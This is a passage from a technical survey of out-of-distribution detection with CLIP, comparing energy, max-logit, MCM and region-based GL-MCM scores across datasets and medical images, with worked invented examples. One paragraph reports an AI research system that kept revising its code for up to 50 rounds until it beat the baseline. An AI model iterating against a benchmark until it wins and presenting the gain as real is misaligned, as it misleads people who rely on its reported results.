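The energy score's good reputation comes largely from classifiers whose final layer was trained on labelled images. The effect of τ depends on its size relative to the differences between the logits. For these classifiers, τ = 1 is often a low temperature because their logits can differ by several units, whereas CLIP's cosine similarities differ by only a few hundredths.

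Liang and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 48.25% for energy and 48.23% for max-logit over six OOD sources, using a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The two rates differed by at most 0.13 points on any one source. With logits this far apart, energy is almost the same score as max-logit.

In the 2022 ImageNet comparison, energy also beat MSP on the layer that Ming and colleagues trained on top of CLIP. Its average FPR95 was 35.92% with CLIP-B/16 and 29.42% with CLIP-L, compared with 59.89% and 53.71% for MSP. These results don't conflict with energy's failure on zero-shot similarities, because the trained layer doesn't use the class texts.

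Energy doesn't always beat MSP, even on a trained layer. Ming and Li trained a layer on Caltech-101 with 16 images per class and got an average FPR95 of 21.37% for energy and 14.04% for MSP. The two methods had similar FPR95 on SUN and Places, but energy's was much higher on iNaturalist (33.77% against 11.79%) and Textures (15.60% against 7.15%). They think that training on so few images overfits the layer and makes it less reliable.

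In *Open Horizons*, a university class project from December 2025, Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues report that CLIP separates known from unknown classes better than two other image encoders do, and that energy is the most stable score across the three. These results are not evidence for zero-shot energy, because they used only CLIP's image encoder and trained a linear layer on top of it with six CIFAR-10 classes. They treated the other four classes as unknown and computed energy at τ = 1 from the layer's logits.

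The published energy threshold confirms that these are not cosine similarities. With CLIP, it is 6.65 after reversing the sign so that higher means more likely ID, but six cosine similarities at τ = 1 can't give an energy above log 6 + 1, about 2.79. The MSP threshold in the same test is 0.9924, so the layer's softmax is close to its maximum for many images, whereas CLIP's similarities produce a nearly flat softmax at τ = 1.

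| Score with CLIP's image encoder | AUROC | ID images rejected when 95% of OOD images are rejected |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.47% | 40.18% |
| Energy | 87.46% | 37.58% |
| Mahalanobis | 87.68% | 51.82% |
| Distance to the five nearest training images | 87.95% | 38.10% |

Bhatti and colleagues call the last column "FPR@95", but they count OOD images as positives, which reverses the usual definition. Their 37.58% is therefore the share of ID images wrongly rejected. It can't be compared with the FPR95 values of the zero-shot scores, which measure the share of OOD images wrongly accepted.

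Energy was better than MSP on both measures, but two scores that compare an image's vector with those of the training images had slightly higher AUROC. The study supports using energy on a layer trained on CLIP's image vectors, but it did not test energy on the similarities between images and class names.

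## What is gained by also scoring parts of the image?

The scores described so far compare the class texts with a single vector that represents the whole image. A photograph of a traffic light may also show cars and pedestrians. If "traffic light" is on the class list and the other objects are not, they pull the vector away from the "traffic light" text. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) note in *GL-MCM* that most of ImageNet's photographs of stretchers also show people.

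The definition of ID doesn't specify whether such a mixed image belongs to a named class. Someone searching for every picture with a traffic light in it would accept the street scene, while someone who wants pictures mainly of traffic lights would reject it. Miyai and colleagues therefore add a second score for the best-matching part of the image and let the user choose how much weight to give it.

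### One vector for each region

CLIP computes information about each part of an image before it merges the parts. The merging step is easiest to see in the versions of CLIP built on the ResNet network, whose last layer computes

image vector = P(a_1 v_1 + … + a_N v_N)

Here v_i is the "value vector" of region i, a_i is the weight that CLIP's attention gives to that region, and P is the projection into the space of the text vectors. The weights add up to one. Because P is linear, projecting each region first gives the same result:

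image vector = a_1 P(v_1) + … + a_N P(v_N)

Skipping the final sum leaves one vector, P(v_i), for each region, and each vector can be compared with the class texts separately. This requires no training. Zhou, Loy and Dai introduced this step in 2022 for segmentation, the task of labelling every part of an image.

The second formula also shows how averaging can obscure a named object. The attention weights don't depend on the user's list. As an invented example, suppose a traffic light receives 20% of the weight and its regions have a similarity of 0.30 to "traffic light", while the other regions have 0.15. The weighted average is only 0.18, before CLIP rescales the vector to length one.

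The widely used ViT-B/16 model divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 regions, each 16 by 16 pixels. A similar procedure extracts a vector for each region from the last attention layer. The model processes the output of that layer further, so the whole-image vector is no longer an exact average of the region vectors.

Region vectors match texts less reliably than whole-image vectors. *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* (2026) explains that CLIP's contrastive training directly optimises only the whole-image output. The value vectors receive some indirect training because they feed into that output, but nothing in training requires a region's vector to match text describing that region.

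### The local score and its weight

Let s_ik be the similarity between region i and the text for class k. The local score applies the MCM formula to every region and keeps the highest value:

local score = max over i and k of exp(s_ik/τ) / [exp(s_i1/τ) + … + exp(s_iK/τ)]

Global-local maximum concept matching (GL-MCM) adds this to the whole-image score:

GL-MCM = MCM + λ × local score

The scores for the whole image and for its parts both come from one pass through the image encoder. In a speed test by Miyai and colleagues, adding the scores for parts raised the time per image from 19 to 32 milliseconds and barely changed memory use.

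At τ = 1, each part is approximately 1/K plus a sharpness divided by K. Ranking images by GL-MCM is therefore nearly the same as ranking them by

whole-image sharpness + λ × sharpness of the best region

The next table applies this to three invented images. One has a small named object among unnamed ones, one has a named object that fills the frame, and one is OOD.

| Image | Whole-image sharpness | Best region's sharpness | Sum at λ = 0.5 | Sum at λ = 1 |
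|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small named object | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.150 | 0.23 |
| Large named object | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.155 | 0.19 |
| OOD | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.130 | 0.17 |

The whole-image score ranks the small object below the OOD image. The local score ranks the large object below it, perhaps because no single region shows enough of the object. Either sum ranks both ID images above the OOD one. Miyai and colleagues show a real pair with this pattern, a cradle that fills a small part of its image and a jacamar (a bird) that fills much of its image. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 also reversed the order of those two images.

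The user can set λ low to favour images dominated by a named object, or high to favour any image that contains one.

Labels still come from the whole-image similarities, so a street scene accepted because of its traffic light could be labeled as another class on the list.

### Tests on ordinary and mixed images

Miyai and colleagues tested the scores with CLIP-B/16 on three ID sets. The first was ImageNet-1k, paired with the four usual OOD sources. They built the other two from MS-COCO and Pascal VOC, collections of everyday scenes in which annotators have marked the objects.

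For MS-COCO, they treated 60 object classes as ID and 20 as OOD, including "person" and "car". They selected 5,000 images that each contained objects from exactly one ID class and at least one OOD class. The Pascal VOC set has 1,000 such images, with 14 ID and six OOD classes. For each set, the OOD images came from iNaturalist, SUN, Textures, the larger ImageNet-22K collection, and the other scene collection.

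The table gives average FPR95 in per cent.

| ID images | MCM | Local score alone | GL-MCM | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 42.74 | 73.59 | 35.25 | 0.5 |
| MS-COCO, mixed images | 73.96 | 65.30 | 62.21 | 1 |
| Pascal VOC, mixed images | 38.88 | 48.72 | 31.12 | 1 |

GL-MCM, which combines the two scores, had the lowest error rate on all three sets, even where the local score alone was much worse than MCM. The two scores must therefore make partly different mistakes. On MS-COCO, the local score alone was better than MCM, as one would expect if the whole-image vector loses small objects. But even GL-MCM accepted more than 60% of the OOD images there.

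To see which images benefited, Miyai and colleagues chose thresholds at which MCM and GL-MCM accepted about the same number of OOD images. At those thresholds, MCM accepted 3,247 of the 5,000 MS-COCO images and GL-MCM accepted 3,817. The largest increase was for traffic lights, from 279 images to 412, followed by cats, dogs and bottles. In another test, where each ID image contained several listed classes as well as unlisted objects, FPR95 fell from 62.30% with MCM to 45.02% with GL-MCM.

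All the ID images in the MS-COCO and Pascal VOC tests are mixed, so accepting a mixed image counts as correct. The tests don't measure how well a low λ works for a user who wants to reject such images.

The gain on ImageNet-1k needs a different explanation, because GL-MCM accepted fewer Places images than MCM did (37.62% against 44.69%). More than half of the hand-checked Places images contained a listed object, so a detector that reliably found such objects anywhere in an image would have accepted more.

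The threshold probably explains this. If the local score lifts the lowest-scoring ID images, the threshold can rise relative to the OOD scores and exclude more OOD images. The small change in AUROC, from 90.77% to 91.51%, fits this explanation because AUROC depends less on those few ID images.

Chen, Fang and Xue (2026), in *Intra-Image Mining and Symmetric Maximum Concept Matching*, found that the benefit differs between kinds of object. They split ImageNet-1k into its first 500 classes, mostly natural categories such as animals, and its last 500, mostly man-made objects. GL-MCM reduced FPR95 only from 14.70% to 13.84% on the first half, but from 49.18% to 40.85% on the second. Man-made objects may more often be pictured among other things, as stretchers are. The second half was also harder to begin with, which left more room for improvement.

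On harder OOD images, also scoring parts of the image can help or hurt. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Local-Prompt* that FPR95 rose from 5.00% with MCM to 10.10% with GL-MCM when ImageNet-10 was ID and the similar classes of ImageNet-20 were OOD. When the two datasets were swapped, it fell from about 12.5% to 9.00%. On ImageNet-1k with the near and far sources of OpenOOD v1.5, De la Jara and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 60.0% for MCM and 53.1% for GL-MCM, although GL-MCM did worse than MCM on some other ID datasets.

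### Choosing λ without OOD images

Miyai and colleagues justify their values of λ by the type of image, giving the whole-image score more weight on ImageNet because its pictures usually centre on one object. But they also compared several values by their error rates on OOD images, and a zero-shot user may not have such images.

On ImageNet-1k, the exact weight of the local score, λ, seems to matter little. *LoCoOp* (2023) and Zeng and colleagues define GL-MCM with equal weights (λ = 1). Zeng and colleagues list an average FPR95 of 35.47% at λ = 1 and 35.25% at λ = 0.5. The higher weight did slightly better on iNaturalist and slightly worse on Places and Textures. Adding the local score made a much larger difference than raising its weight from 0.5 to 1.

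A user with some ID images can at least check whether a choice of λ serves its purpose. For each candidate λ, they can set the threshold to accept 95% of those images and look at the rejected 5%. If these are mostly mixed images that ought to pass, a higher λ may help. This check doesn't measure how many OOD images each setting accepts, so it can't identify the λ with the lowest FPR95.

Published results sometimes hide this difficulty. In *OT-DETECTOR*, Liu and colleagues combine two scores with a weight that they chose separately for each OOD source, from 0 for Places to 0.6 for Textures. With these weights, their average FPR95 is 23.65%. Based on their results for other weights, the best single weight for all four sources would have given 24.75%. The difference is small, but finding even that single weight required OOD images.

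### The temperature of the local score

Miyai and colleagues also found that raising the temperature τ from 0.01 to 1 reduced GL-MCM's FPR95 from 50.72% to 35.25% on ImageNet-1k, from 43.92% to 31.12% on Pascal VOC and from 64.89% to 62.21% on MS-COCO.

They describe this as a test of the temperature in the local formula. If they left the whole-image score at τ = 1, the comparison also changed how much each score affects the ranking. With 1,000 classes, whole-image MCM scores at τ = 1 differ by only about 0.0001, while a local score at τ = 0.01 can range from near 0 to near 1. The local score would then determine almost every ranking, and part of the increase in error would come from the whole-image score having almost no effect.

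Another of their experiments avoids this problem because it uses regions alone. Its region vectors come from SAN, a segmentation model that adds a small trained network to CLIP. Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 1 reduced FPR95 from 69.81% to 48.29% on ImageNet-1k and from 21.48% to 16.40% on Pascal VOC, so a high temperature seems to help region scores too.

The same experiment supports the view that plain CLIP's region vectors are a weak point. On Pascal VOC, the local score alone had an FPR95 of 48.72% with plain CLIP and 16.40% with SAN. Adding the whole-image score to SAN's local score lowered FPR95 only slightly on Pascal VOC, to 16.26%, but lowered it from 48.29% to 32.91% on ImageNet-1k.

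### Chance matches and the Textures images

Taking a maximum over 196 regions gives an OOD image many opportunities to match something on the list. Suppose that each region of an OOD image has a 1% chance of scoring above some high value. If the regions were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be

1 − 0.99^196 ≈ 86%

Neighbouring regions resemble one another, so the real number of independent opportunities is smaller. With 20 of them, the chance would still be 18%.

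Chance matches narrow the gap between ID and OOD scores, even though both groups of images get the same number of opportunities for them. The score of an ID image may already come from a region that shows the named object, in which case chance matches elsewhere don't change it. They matter most for images without a good match. A longer class list increases the risk of chance matches, because each region then has more texts to match.

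The local score did worst on Textures. With ImageNet-1k as ID, its FPR95 was 92.39%, close to the 95% expected from guessing. Adding it to MCM improved FPR95 from 57.77% to 55.20% but worsened AUROC from 86.11% to 85.54%. With MS-COCO as ID, GL-MCM did clearly worse than MCM on Textures, with an FPR95 of 72.08% against 65.10%.

Miyai and colleagues don't identify a cause. They observe that GL-MCM does improve detection on Textures with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, and leave the difference between the models for future work. Perhaps a small patch of stripes or scales looks like part of a listed animal without the rest of the picture. Some of the apparent errors may also be correct acceptances, since about a quarter of the hand-checked Textures images contained a listed object. But neither explanation accounts for the different result with ResNet-50, so how each model represents image regions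 must matter too.

### Region scores with learned prompts

A user with a few labelled images per class can replace the fixed prompt with one learned by CoOp. LoCoOp, a variant of CoOp, also uses the regions of each training image that don't seem to show the image's class. It trains the prompt so that these regions match no class in particular.

Region scores improve detection with both CoOp and LoCoOp. With 16 images per class on ImageNet-1k, Miyai and colleagues found that switching from MCM to GL-MCM reduced the average FPR95 from 36.83% to 30.03% for CoOp and from 33.98% to 28.68% for LoCoOp. LoCoOp had the lowest FPR95 after the switch, but its reduction of 5.3 points was smaller than the 6.8 points for CoOp and the 7.5 points without any training. Miyai and colleagues still describe GL-MCM as especially compatible with LoCoOp, on the grounds that LoCoOp trains on regions.

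Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found similar gains when they trained LoCoOp themselves. Its FPR95 fell from 34.36% to 29.39% with 16 images per class and from 40.54% to 34.57% with one. The FPR95 of their own method, which keeps the learned prompts close to CLIP's original behaviour, fell from 33.99% to 28.83% with 16 images per class. Textures was again the exception, with slightly higher error rates for both methods at 16 images per class.

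Zeng and colleagues argue that one prompt can't work well for both whole images and regions, because text that describes a whole image may not describe a part of it. They keep the ordinary prompts for the whole-image score and learn a second set for regions. They also learn 300 "negative" prompts from crops that match the image's class poorly. With four images per class, this method had an FPR95 of 27.66%, compared with 31.46% for LoCoOp.

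### Other ways to match regions with classes

Averaging the scores of several regions reduces the effect of a single chance match. Zeng and colleagues replace the maximum with the mean of the k highest region scores. Chen and colleagues tested this with k = 50 and no learned prompts, and the average FPR95 on ImageNet-1k fell from 35.47% to 33.57%. The error rate on Textures did not improve.

With prompts they had trained on 16 images per class, the same change reduced FPR95 from 32.9% to 26.8%. They had trained those prompts on the 50 best-matching regions of each image, so the prompts suited a score that uses 50 regions. The larger gain therefore doesn't show that averaging is generally this much better.

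Miyai and colleagues had tried another average, over all the regions whose best match was the same class. Combined with MCM, it did slightly better than GL-MCM on ImageNet-1k (33.62% against 35.25%) but worse on Pascal VOC (37.94% against 31.12%). Averaging reduces the effect of chance matches, but it can weaken the signal from a small object that appears in only a few regions.

In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) gave an AI system the GL-MCM paper and code and had it look for an improvement. The system proposed filtering and weighting image regions by their entropy, so that misleading regions would count for less. It revised its code for up to 50 rounds, until the new variant beat GL-MCM, a procedure that tends to select lucky results. The researchers caution that the gains were small and might be due to chance.

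Chen and colleagues add a score that, for each class, applies a softmax over the regions of the image instead of over the classes. A class gets a high value if it matches some regions much better than the rest, and a low one if it matches all regions equally. This should help with uniform patterns, although they don't report its separate effect on Textures. With the same learned prompts, adding this score reduced the average FPR95 from 26.8% to 23.0%, and negative prompts reduced it to 21.4%.

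Both lower figures are below the minimum of about 27% implied by the hand counts, so part of the improvement may come from rejecting images that contain a listed object.

*OT-DETECTOR* uses crops of the image instead of CLIP's internal regions. Liu and colleagues take 256 random crops, encode each separately and discard those whose predicted label differs from that of the whole image. They then combine the 20 remaining crops with the largest gap between their top two class scores. Scoring the combined vector instead of the original reduced FPR95 from 42.74% to 38.67% on ImageNet-1k, before they added the rest of their method. Encoding the crops takes far more computation than GL-MCM's single pass. The method can remove clutter around an object that CLIP has recognised, but if CLIP's label for the whole image misses a small named object, the filter discards the crops that show it.

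## Does the same score win on every dataset?

No score wins on every dataset, and changing only the class list and the images can reverse the ranking. De la Jara and colleagues ran seven detectors on seventeen ID datasets, using the same model (CLIP-B/16), prompt ("a photo of a" plus the class name) and scoring code throughout. Five of the detectors are the scores explained so far: MSP, max-logit, energy at τ = 1, MCM and GL-MCM. The other two are NegLabel, which needs extra words, and a Mahalanobis score, which needs ID images.

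ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-200, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST each have their own OOD images, taken from OpenOOD v1.5. For MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, these include letters, clothes and scenes. The other twelve datasets share one pool of OOD images from the five sources that OpenOOD uses for ImageNet. Because the pool is fixed, any difference in results between the bird and pet datasets must come from the class names or the ID images.

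The shared pool's sources are meant to avoid ImageNet's classes, but nobody removed pictures that show classes on the other lists. De la Jara and colleagues therefore call these tests stress tests rather than strict tests of unlisted classes. They also leave the textures dataset out of their averages because the pool contains pictures from the same collection.

The table shows FPR95 in per cent for seven of the datasets.

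| ID dataset | MSP | Max-logit | Energy, τ = 1 | MCM | GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 68 | 75 | 97 | 61 | 51 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 77 | 2 | 21 | 23 | 47 |
| Oxford Pets | 34 | 0 | 22 | 8 | 11 |
| EuroSAT (satellite tiles) | 98 | 61 | 22 | 98 | 88 |
| Quickdraw (line drawings) | 97 | 40 | 16 | 97 | 96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87 | 65 | 78 | 83 | 68 |
| MNIST (digits) | 35 | 24 | 33 | 32 | 32 |

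These results come from fixed samples of 2,400 ID and 1,500 OOD images, so differences of a point or two mean little. They differ slightly from the earlier figures for the same datasets, which come from a separate run on all the images.

Max-logit had a lower error rate than MCM on eight of the sixteen datasets that count towards the averages, and a higher one on the other eight. Among the five scores in the table, GL-MCM won outright on seven datasets, max-logit on five and energy on two; the other two were ties. MCM never came first, although it was the best whole-image score on both ImageNet lists.

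Max-logit had the lowest average FPR95 of the five, at 51.3%, followed by GL-MCM at 52.4% and MCM at 55.8%. But max-logit accepted nearly every OOD image on one dataset, so its average would be misleading for a user with that kind of image.

The two detectors with extra resources averaged much lower, at 34.9% for Mahalanobis and 36.5% for NegLabel, but they failed on other datasets. Mahalanobis had an FPR95 of 0% on Pets and 96% on ImageNet-1k. NegLabel had the lowest FPR95 on ImageNet-1k, at 47%, but reached 89% on CIFAR-100 and 70% on MNIST. NegLabel is supposed to choose words that suit the class list, but about nine in ten of the words it chose for other datasets were the same as those it chose for ImageNet.

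### Why the ranking reverses

The earlier approximations explain most of these reversals. At τ = 1, MCM ranks images by sharpness and energy ranks them by average similarity. Max-logit is the sum of the two, so it does well when both separate in-distribution images from out-of-distribution ones, and worse when one of them tends to be higher for out-of-distribution images.

Max-logit did better than both energy and MCM on six of the sixteen datasets. On those six, energy and MCM both had error rates well below the 95% expected from guessing. On each of the other ten, at least one of the two was close to guessing or worse, and max-logit never did better than both.

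A rough calculation reproduces many of the numbers. If average similarity and sharpness are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread for both quantities and for both ID and OOD images, the error rates of energy and MCM determine the error rate of their sum.

| ID dataset | Max-logit, calculated | Max-logit, measured |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 80 | 75 |
| CUB-200 | 4 | 2 |
| Oxford Pets | 1 | 0 |
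| EuroSAT | 59 | 61 |
| Quickdraw | 48 | 40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71 | 65 |
| MNIST | 9 | 24 |

Only MNIST is far off. Perhaps average similarity and sharpness tend to fail on the same images there, so adding them would help less.

On ImageNet-1k, the average similarity is slightly misleading. Liang and colleagues measured this with CLIP-B/16, and dividing their logits by 100 gives cosine similarities:

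| Images | Highest similarity | Average of the other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k (ID) | 0.308 | 0.173 | 0.135 |
| iNaturalist (OOD) | 0.265 | 0.179 | 0.086 |
| SUN (OOD) | 0.267 | 0.179 | 0.088 |
| Textures (OOD) | 0.287 | 0.189 | 0.098 |

On average, the highest similarity of a Textures image is only 0.021 below that of an ImageNet image, while the difference in the last column is 0.037. Textures images match the whole list a little better than ImageNet images do, which raises their highest similarity and partly hides their lack of a clear best match.

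By contrast, all 200 names in the bird list describe birds, so a photograph of any bird is fairly similar to all of them and a photograph of a chair is similar to none. The average similarity is therefore good evidence of whether an image is in-distribution, but MCM discards it. Energy depends on the average but hardly on the best match, and it wrongly accepts 21% of the OOD images, about as many as MCM (23%). Max-logit depends on both and wrongly accepts only 2%.

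That 2% also suggests that class overlap is a minor problem for the birds. Max-logit's threshold accepts 95% of the ID bird photographs, so it would probably have accepted most pool images that showed a listed species, which means there can't have been many of them.

### An ID image that MCM ranks too low

The earlier example of a dog and a wolf favoured MCM. A second example shows the opposite case. Suppose the list holds four species of gull. Image C shows one of them and has similarities of 0.33, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.31. Image D shows a bicycle, which is OOD, and has similarities of 0.20, 0.16, 0.15 and 0.15. (The figures are invented.)

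For C, MCM at τ = 1 is 1/(1 + 3 exp(−0.02)) = 0.254. For D, it is 1/(1 + exp(−0.04) + 2 exp(−0.05)) = 0.259.

| Score | Image C (ID) | Image D (OOD) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-logit | 0.33 | 0.20 | C |
| Energy, τ = 1 | 1.701 | 1.552 | C |
| MCM, τ = 1 | 0.254 | 0.259 | D |
| MSP, τ = 0.01 | 0.711 | 0.969 | D |

The gull matches all four names on the list far better than the bicycle does, but it matches them almost equally well. The bicycle matches all four poorly, though one slightly better than the rest. Any MCM threshold that accepts the gull therefore accepts the bicycle too.

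Changing the temperature doesn't help in this example. The gull's highest similarity is 0.02 above each of its others, while the bicycle's is at least 0.04 above each of its others, and this larger gap gives the bicycle a higher MCM score at every temperature.

### Satellite tiles and drawings

MCM's FPR95 on EuroSAT was 98%, slightly worse than guessing. De la Jara and colleagues explain that satellite tiles are very different from the photographs CLIP can match to descriptions, so even the ID images don't match one class name much better than the others. Energy had an FPR95 of 22% on the same images because the tiles match the ten class names better on average than ordinary photographs do.

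A sharp match can be misleading on EuroSAT, whose class names include "forest", "river" and "herbaceous vegetation". A close-up of a plant may match "herbaceous vegetation" much better than the other names, while a blurred tile of real vegetation matches several names about equally. In the separate run on all images, MCM accepted nearly every iNaturalist plant photograph. Some of these acceptances are arguably correct, since the label fits the picture even though the viewpoint doesn't.

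The Quickdraw result has the same problem. Quickdraw is one of five drawn or designed styles that De la Jara and colleagues took from DomainNet, a collection of images of the same 345 classes in different styles. The class names include "flower", "leaf" and "tree", and the OOD pool includes photographs of plants. If ID means belonging to a named class, a detector should accept a photograph of a flower. Energy's FPR95 of 16% on Quickdraw therefore mostly shows that it separates line drawings from photographs.

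DomainNet also shows how much the ID images matter, because the class names and the OOD pool are the same for all five styles.

| ID style | Max-logit | Energy, τ = 1 | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickdraw | 40 | 16 | 97 |
| Clipart | 97 | 100 | 85 |
| Painting | 99 | 99 | 90 |
| Sketch | 97 | 99 | 88 |
| Infograph | 100 | 100 | 87 |

Energy is the best of the three scores on the Quickdraw drawings but roughly the worst on the paintings. The Quickdraw images must match the class names better on average than the photographs in the pool do, while many of the paintings match them worse. The words "a photo of a" in the prompt may favour the photographs, but that can't explain why Quickdraw is different. A user can't predict which score will work best from the class list alone.

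### Why the region score hurts on birds

GL-MCM adds the MCM score of the best-matching region to that of the whole image. This helped on ImageNet-1k and reduced FPR95 from 52% to 38% on Pascal VOC, whose photographs often show several objects, but it raised FPR95 from 23% to 47% on CUB-200.

De la Jara and colleagues don't give a reason. Part of the reason is that the region score uses the same kind of softmax as MCM, so it can't restore the information that makes max-logit so accurate on birds. But that would explain only a lack of improvement.

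The region score probably also favours OOD images. A patch of brown wing could belong to dozens of the 200 species, so the regions of an ID photograph may not match any one name much better than the others. A region of an OOD photograph may match a distinctive name by chance, as a red patch might match "cardinal". Suppose the bird has a whole-image sharpness of 0.06 and a best-region sharpness of 0.04, and the OOD image has 0.04 and 0.07 (invented figures). The whole-image score ranks them correctly, but adding the two scores with equal weights gives 0.10 for the bird and 0.11 for the OOD image, which reverses the order.

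A list limited to one subject doesn't always cause this problem. The region score raised FPR95 only from 8% to 11% on Pets, and lowered it from 10% to 6% on Food-101. Small parts of a dish may be easier to recognise than small parts of a bird, because a few chips look much like a whole plate of them.

### The effect of the number of classes

Adding class names changes the scores even if the images stay the same. To isolate this effect, De la Jara and colleagues drew eight random subsets of ImageNet's classes at each of several sizes and tested them against a fixed set of OOD images. As the subsets grew, max-logit fell further behind MCM.

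An OOD image has more chances of a good match as the list of class names grows. If its similarities were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest would exceed their mean by an average of 0.046 with 10 names, 0.075 with 100 and 0.097 with 1,000. An ID image already matches its own class, so extra names usually raise its highest similarity less. The difference in sharpness between ID and OOD images therefore shrinks.

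This affects max-logit and MCM alike, but max-logit also has to cope with variation in the average similarity from image to image. The earlier invented model had standard deviations of 0.02 for sharpness and 0.03 for the average, with the same mean average in both groups. In that model, reducing the difference in sharpness gives:

| Difference in sharpness | FPR95 of sharpness | FPR95 of max-logit |
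|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0% | 5% |
| 0.08 | 1% | 28% |
| 0.04 | 36% | 70% |

Which score does better can depend more on what the classes are than on how many there are. CUB-200, a dataset of birds, and ImageNet-200 both have 200 classes, and their OOD images come from the same five sources. Max-logit did better on CUB-200, with an FPR95 of 2% compared with 23% for MCM, but MCM did better on ImageNet-200, with 34% compared with 47% for max-logit.

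Longer class lists also generally make detection harder, as the earlier results for 200 and 1,000 ImageNet classes showed. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues made the same comparison and found that MCM's AUROC fell more on near OOD images (from 84.6% to 68.9%) than on far ones (from 96.9% to 91.3%). The 200 classes are a fixed selection, though, so part of the drop may come from which classes are included rather than how many.

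The problem predates CLIP-based detection. In *MOS* (2021), Huang and Li trained ordinary classifiers on subsets of ImageNet and scored images with MSP. FPR95 rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000.

### Other comparisons on the same data

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also compared several scores using CLIP-B/16. They combined max-logit and MSP with TAG, which averages the scores over altered versions of the prompts. Each cell gives AUROC in per cent for near and far OOD images, where higher is better.

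| ID dataset | MCM | GL-MCM | MSP with TAG | Max-logit with TAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternNet (satellite images) | 71.9 / 86.8 | 74.0 / 91.3 | 71.4 / 86.2 | 71.8 / 97.2 |
| Textures | 61.8 / 86.9 | 61.9 / 87.0 | 57.4 / 85.3 | 58.4 / 79.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.6 / 79.1 | 75.2 / 83.4 | 67.5 / 78.4 | 74.6 / 83.3 |
| ImageNet-200 | 84.6 / 96.9 | 85.8 / 97.1 | 86.0 / 95.8 | 82.9 / 94.8 |
| ImageNet-1k | 68.9 / 91.3 | 71.0 / 92.0 | 69.9 / 87.6 | 66.3 / 86.4 |

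The main reversals appear here too. Max-logit did better than MCM on CIFAR-100 and on far OOD images for the satellite list, but worse on both ImageNet lists. TAG alone can't explain these reversals, because they also appear between the two columns that use TAG.

In the satellite row, max-logit beat MCM only on the far OOD images. It led by about ten points on these, which include digits and everyday scenes, but the two scores were level on the near OOD images, which are satellite images of land types not on the list. Absolute similarity seems to help CLIP recognise that a picture is a satellite image, but not tell whether the list names what it shows. EuroSAT's OOD pool in the larger audit consisted of general photographs, so energy's good result there may not hold for a user who needs to reject unlisted land types.

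The two studies had opposite results on textures. Max-logit had fewer errors than MCM (76% against 87%) in the row that De la Jara and colleagues excluded from their averages, but a lower AUROC in the table above. The studies used different classes, OOD images and measures, so either difference may depend on the details of the test.

The choice of OOD images can also change whether max-logit or MCM performs better, as the earlier comparison on ImageNet-1k showed. This may help explain an early disagreement about the softmax. In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023), Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv used CLIP's highest cosine similarity as the score and suggested that softmax scaling worsens the ordering of ID and OOD images. Their benchmark grades OOD classes by difficulty, and CLIP's lead over other models shrank at the harder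 levels. They suspect that these levels contain more classes whose descriptions resemble those of ID classes.

### Medical images

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* compares four scores using models trained on medical images and text. Each list has only two names. The OOD images below are either scans of an unlisted disease or ordinary photographs from ImageNet. All figures are AUROC in per cent.

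| Listed images | OOD images | Max-logit | Energy | MCM | GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | Unlisted disease | 40.3 | 39.8 | 53.9 | 52.1 |
| Eye | Ordinary photographs | 73.8 | 71.4 | 76.4 | 74.1 |
| Chest | Unlisted disease | 44.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 54.5 |
| Chest | Ordinary photographs | 47.2 | 45.4 | 62.9 | 54.2 |
| Tissue | Unlisted disease | 60.9 | 49.9 | 55.9 | 50.3 |
| Tissue | Ordinary photographs | 83.2 | 84.0 | 51.9 | 55.1 |

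Each test used about 300 ID and 300 OOD images, so a difference of two or three points could be chance. The reversal for ordinary photographs is much larger. MCM did about 16 points better than max-logit on the chest list and 31 points worse on the tissue list. The photographs probably match both tissue names poorly, which max-logit detects. MCM measures only how much better one name fits than the other, and one can still fit slightly better even when both fit poorly.

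No score exceeded 61% on unlisted diseases. The choice of score mattered less there than the similarities themselves, which contain little information about whether a disease is on the list.

Islam, Panambur and colleagues (2026), in *CLASP*, used two medical models to test MCM and GL-MCM on tissue samples, chest X-rays and brain scans. They also included a Mahalanobis score fitted to unlabelled ID images. They didn't test max-logit or energy, so their results can't show whether removing the softmax would help.

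Their tissue test has only one ID class, described by ten prompts with the same meaning. MCM is a poor fit for such a list because an ID image should match all ten prompts about equally, and MCM gives a low score to an image that does. With the UniMedCLIP model, MCM had an AUROC of 47.3% on near OOD images, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 80.5% for the Mahalanobis score.

The chest X-ray test shows that prompts can matter even when the ID images stay the same. Islam and colleagues used X-rays of normal chests and pneumonia as the ID images, first with two prompts and then with eight. The table gives MCM's AUROC with UniMedCLIP.

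| OOD images | Two prompts | Eight prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Other findings in adult chests | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Children's chest X-rays | 46.8 | 78.4 |
| Ordinary photographs | 27.6 | 84.6 |

MCM tended to score ordinary photographs above chest X-rays with two prompts, but usually ranked them correctly with eight. The test changed both the content and the number of prompts, so either could explain the improvement. The children's X-rays are also not clearly OOD in the sense used here, because a child's chest can be normal or show pneumonia too. For findings not on the list, the extra prompts made no difference, and the Mahalanobis score reached only 62.0%.

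## Does the same score win on every model?

Changing the model can also change which score does best, even when the class names and the images stay the same.

### Size and architecture within CLIP

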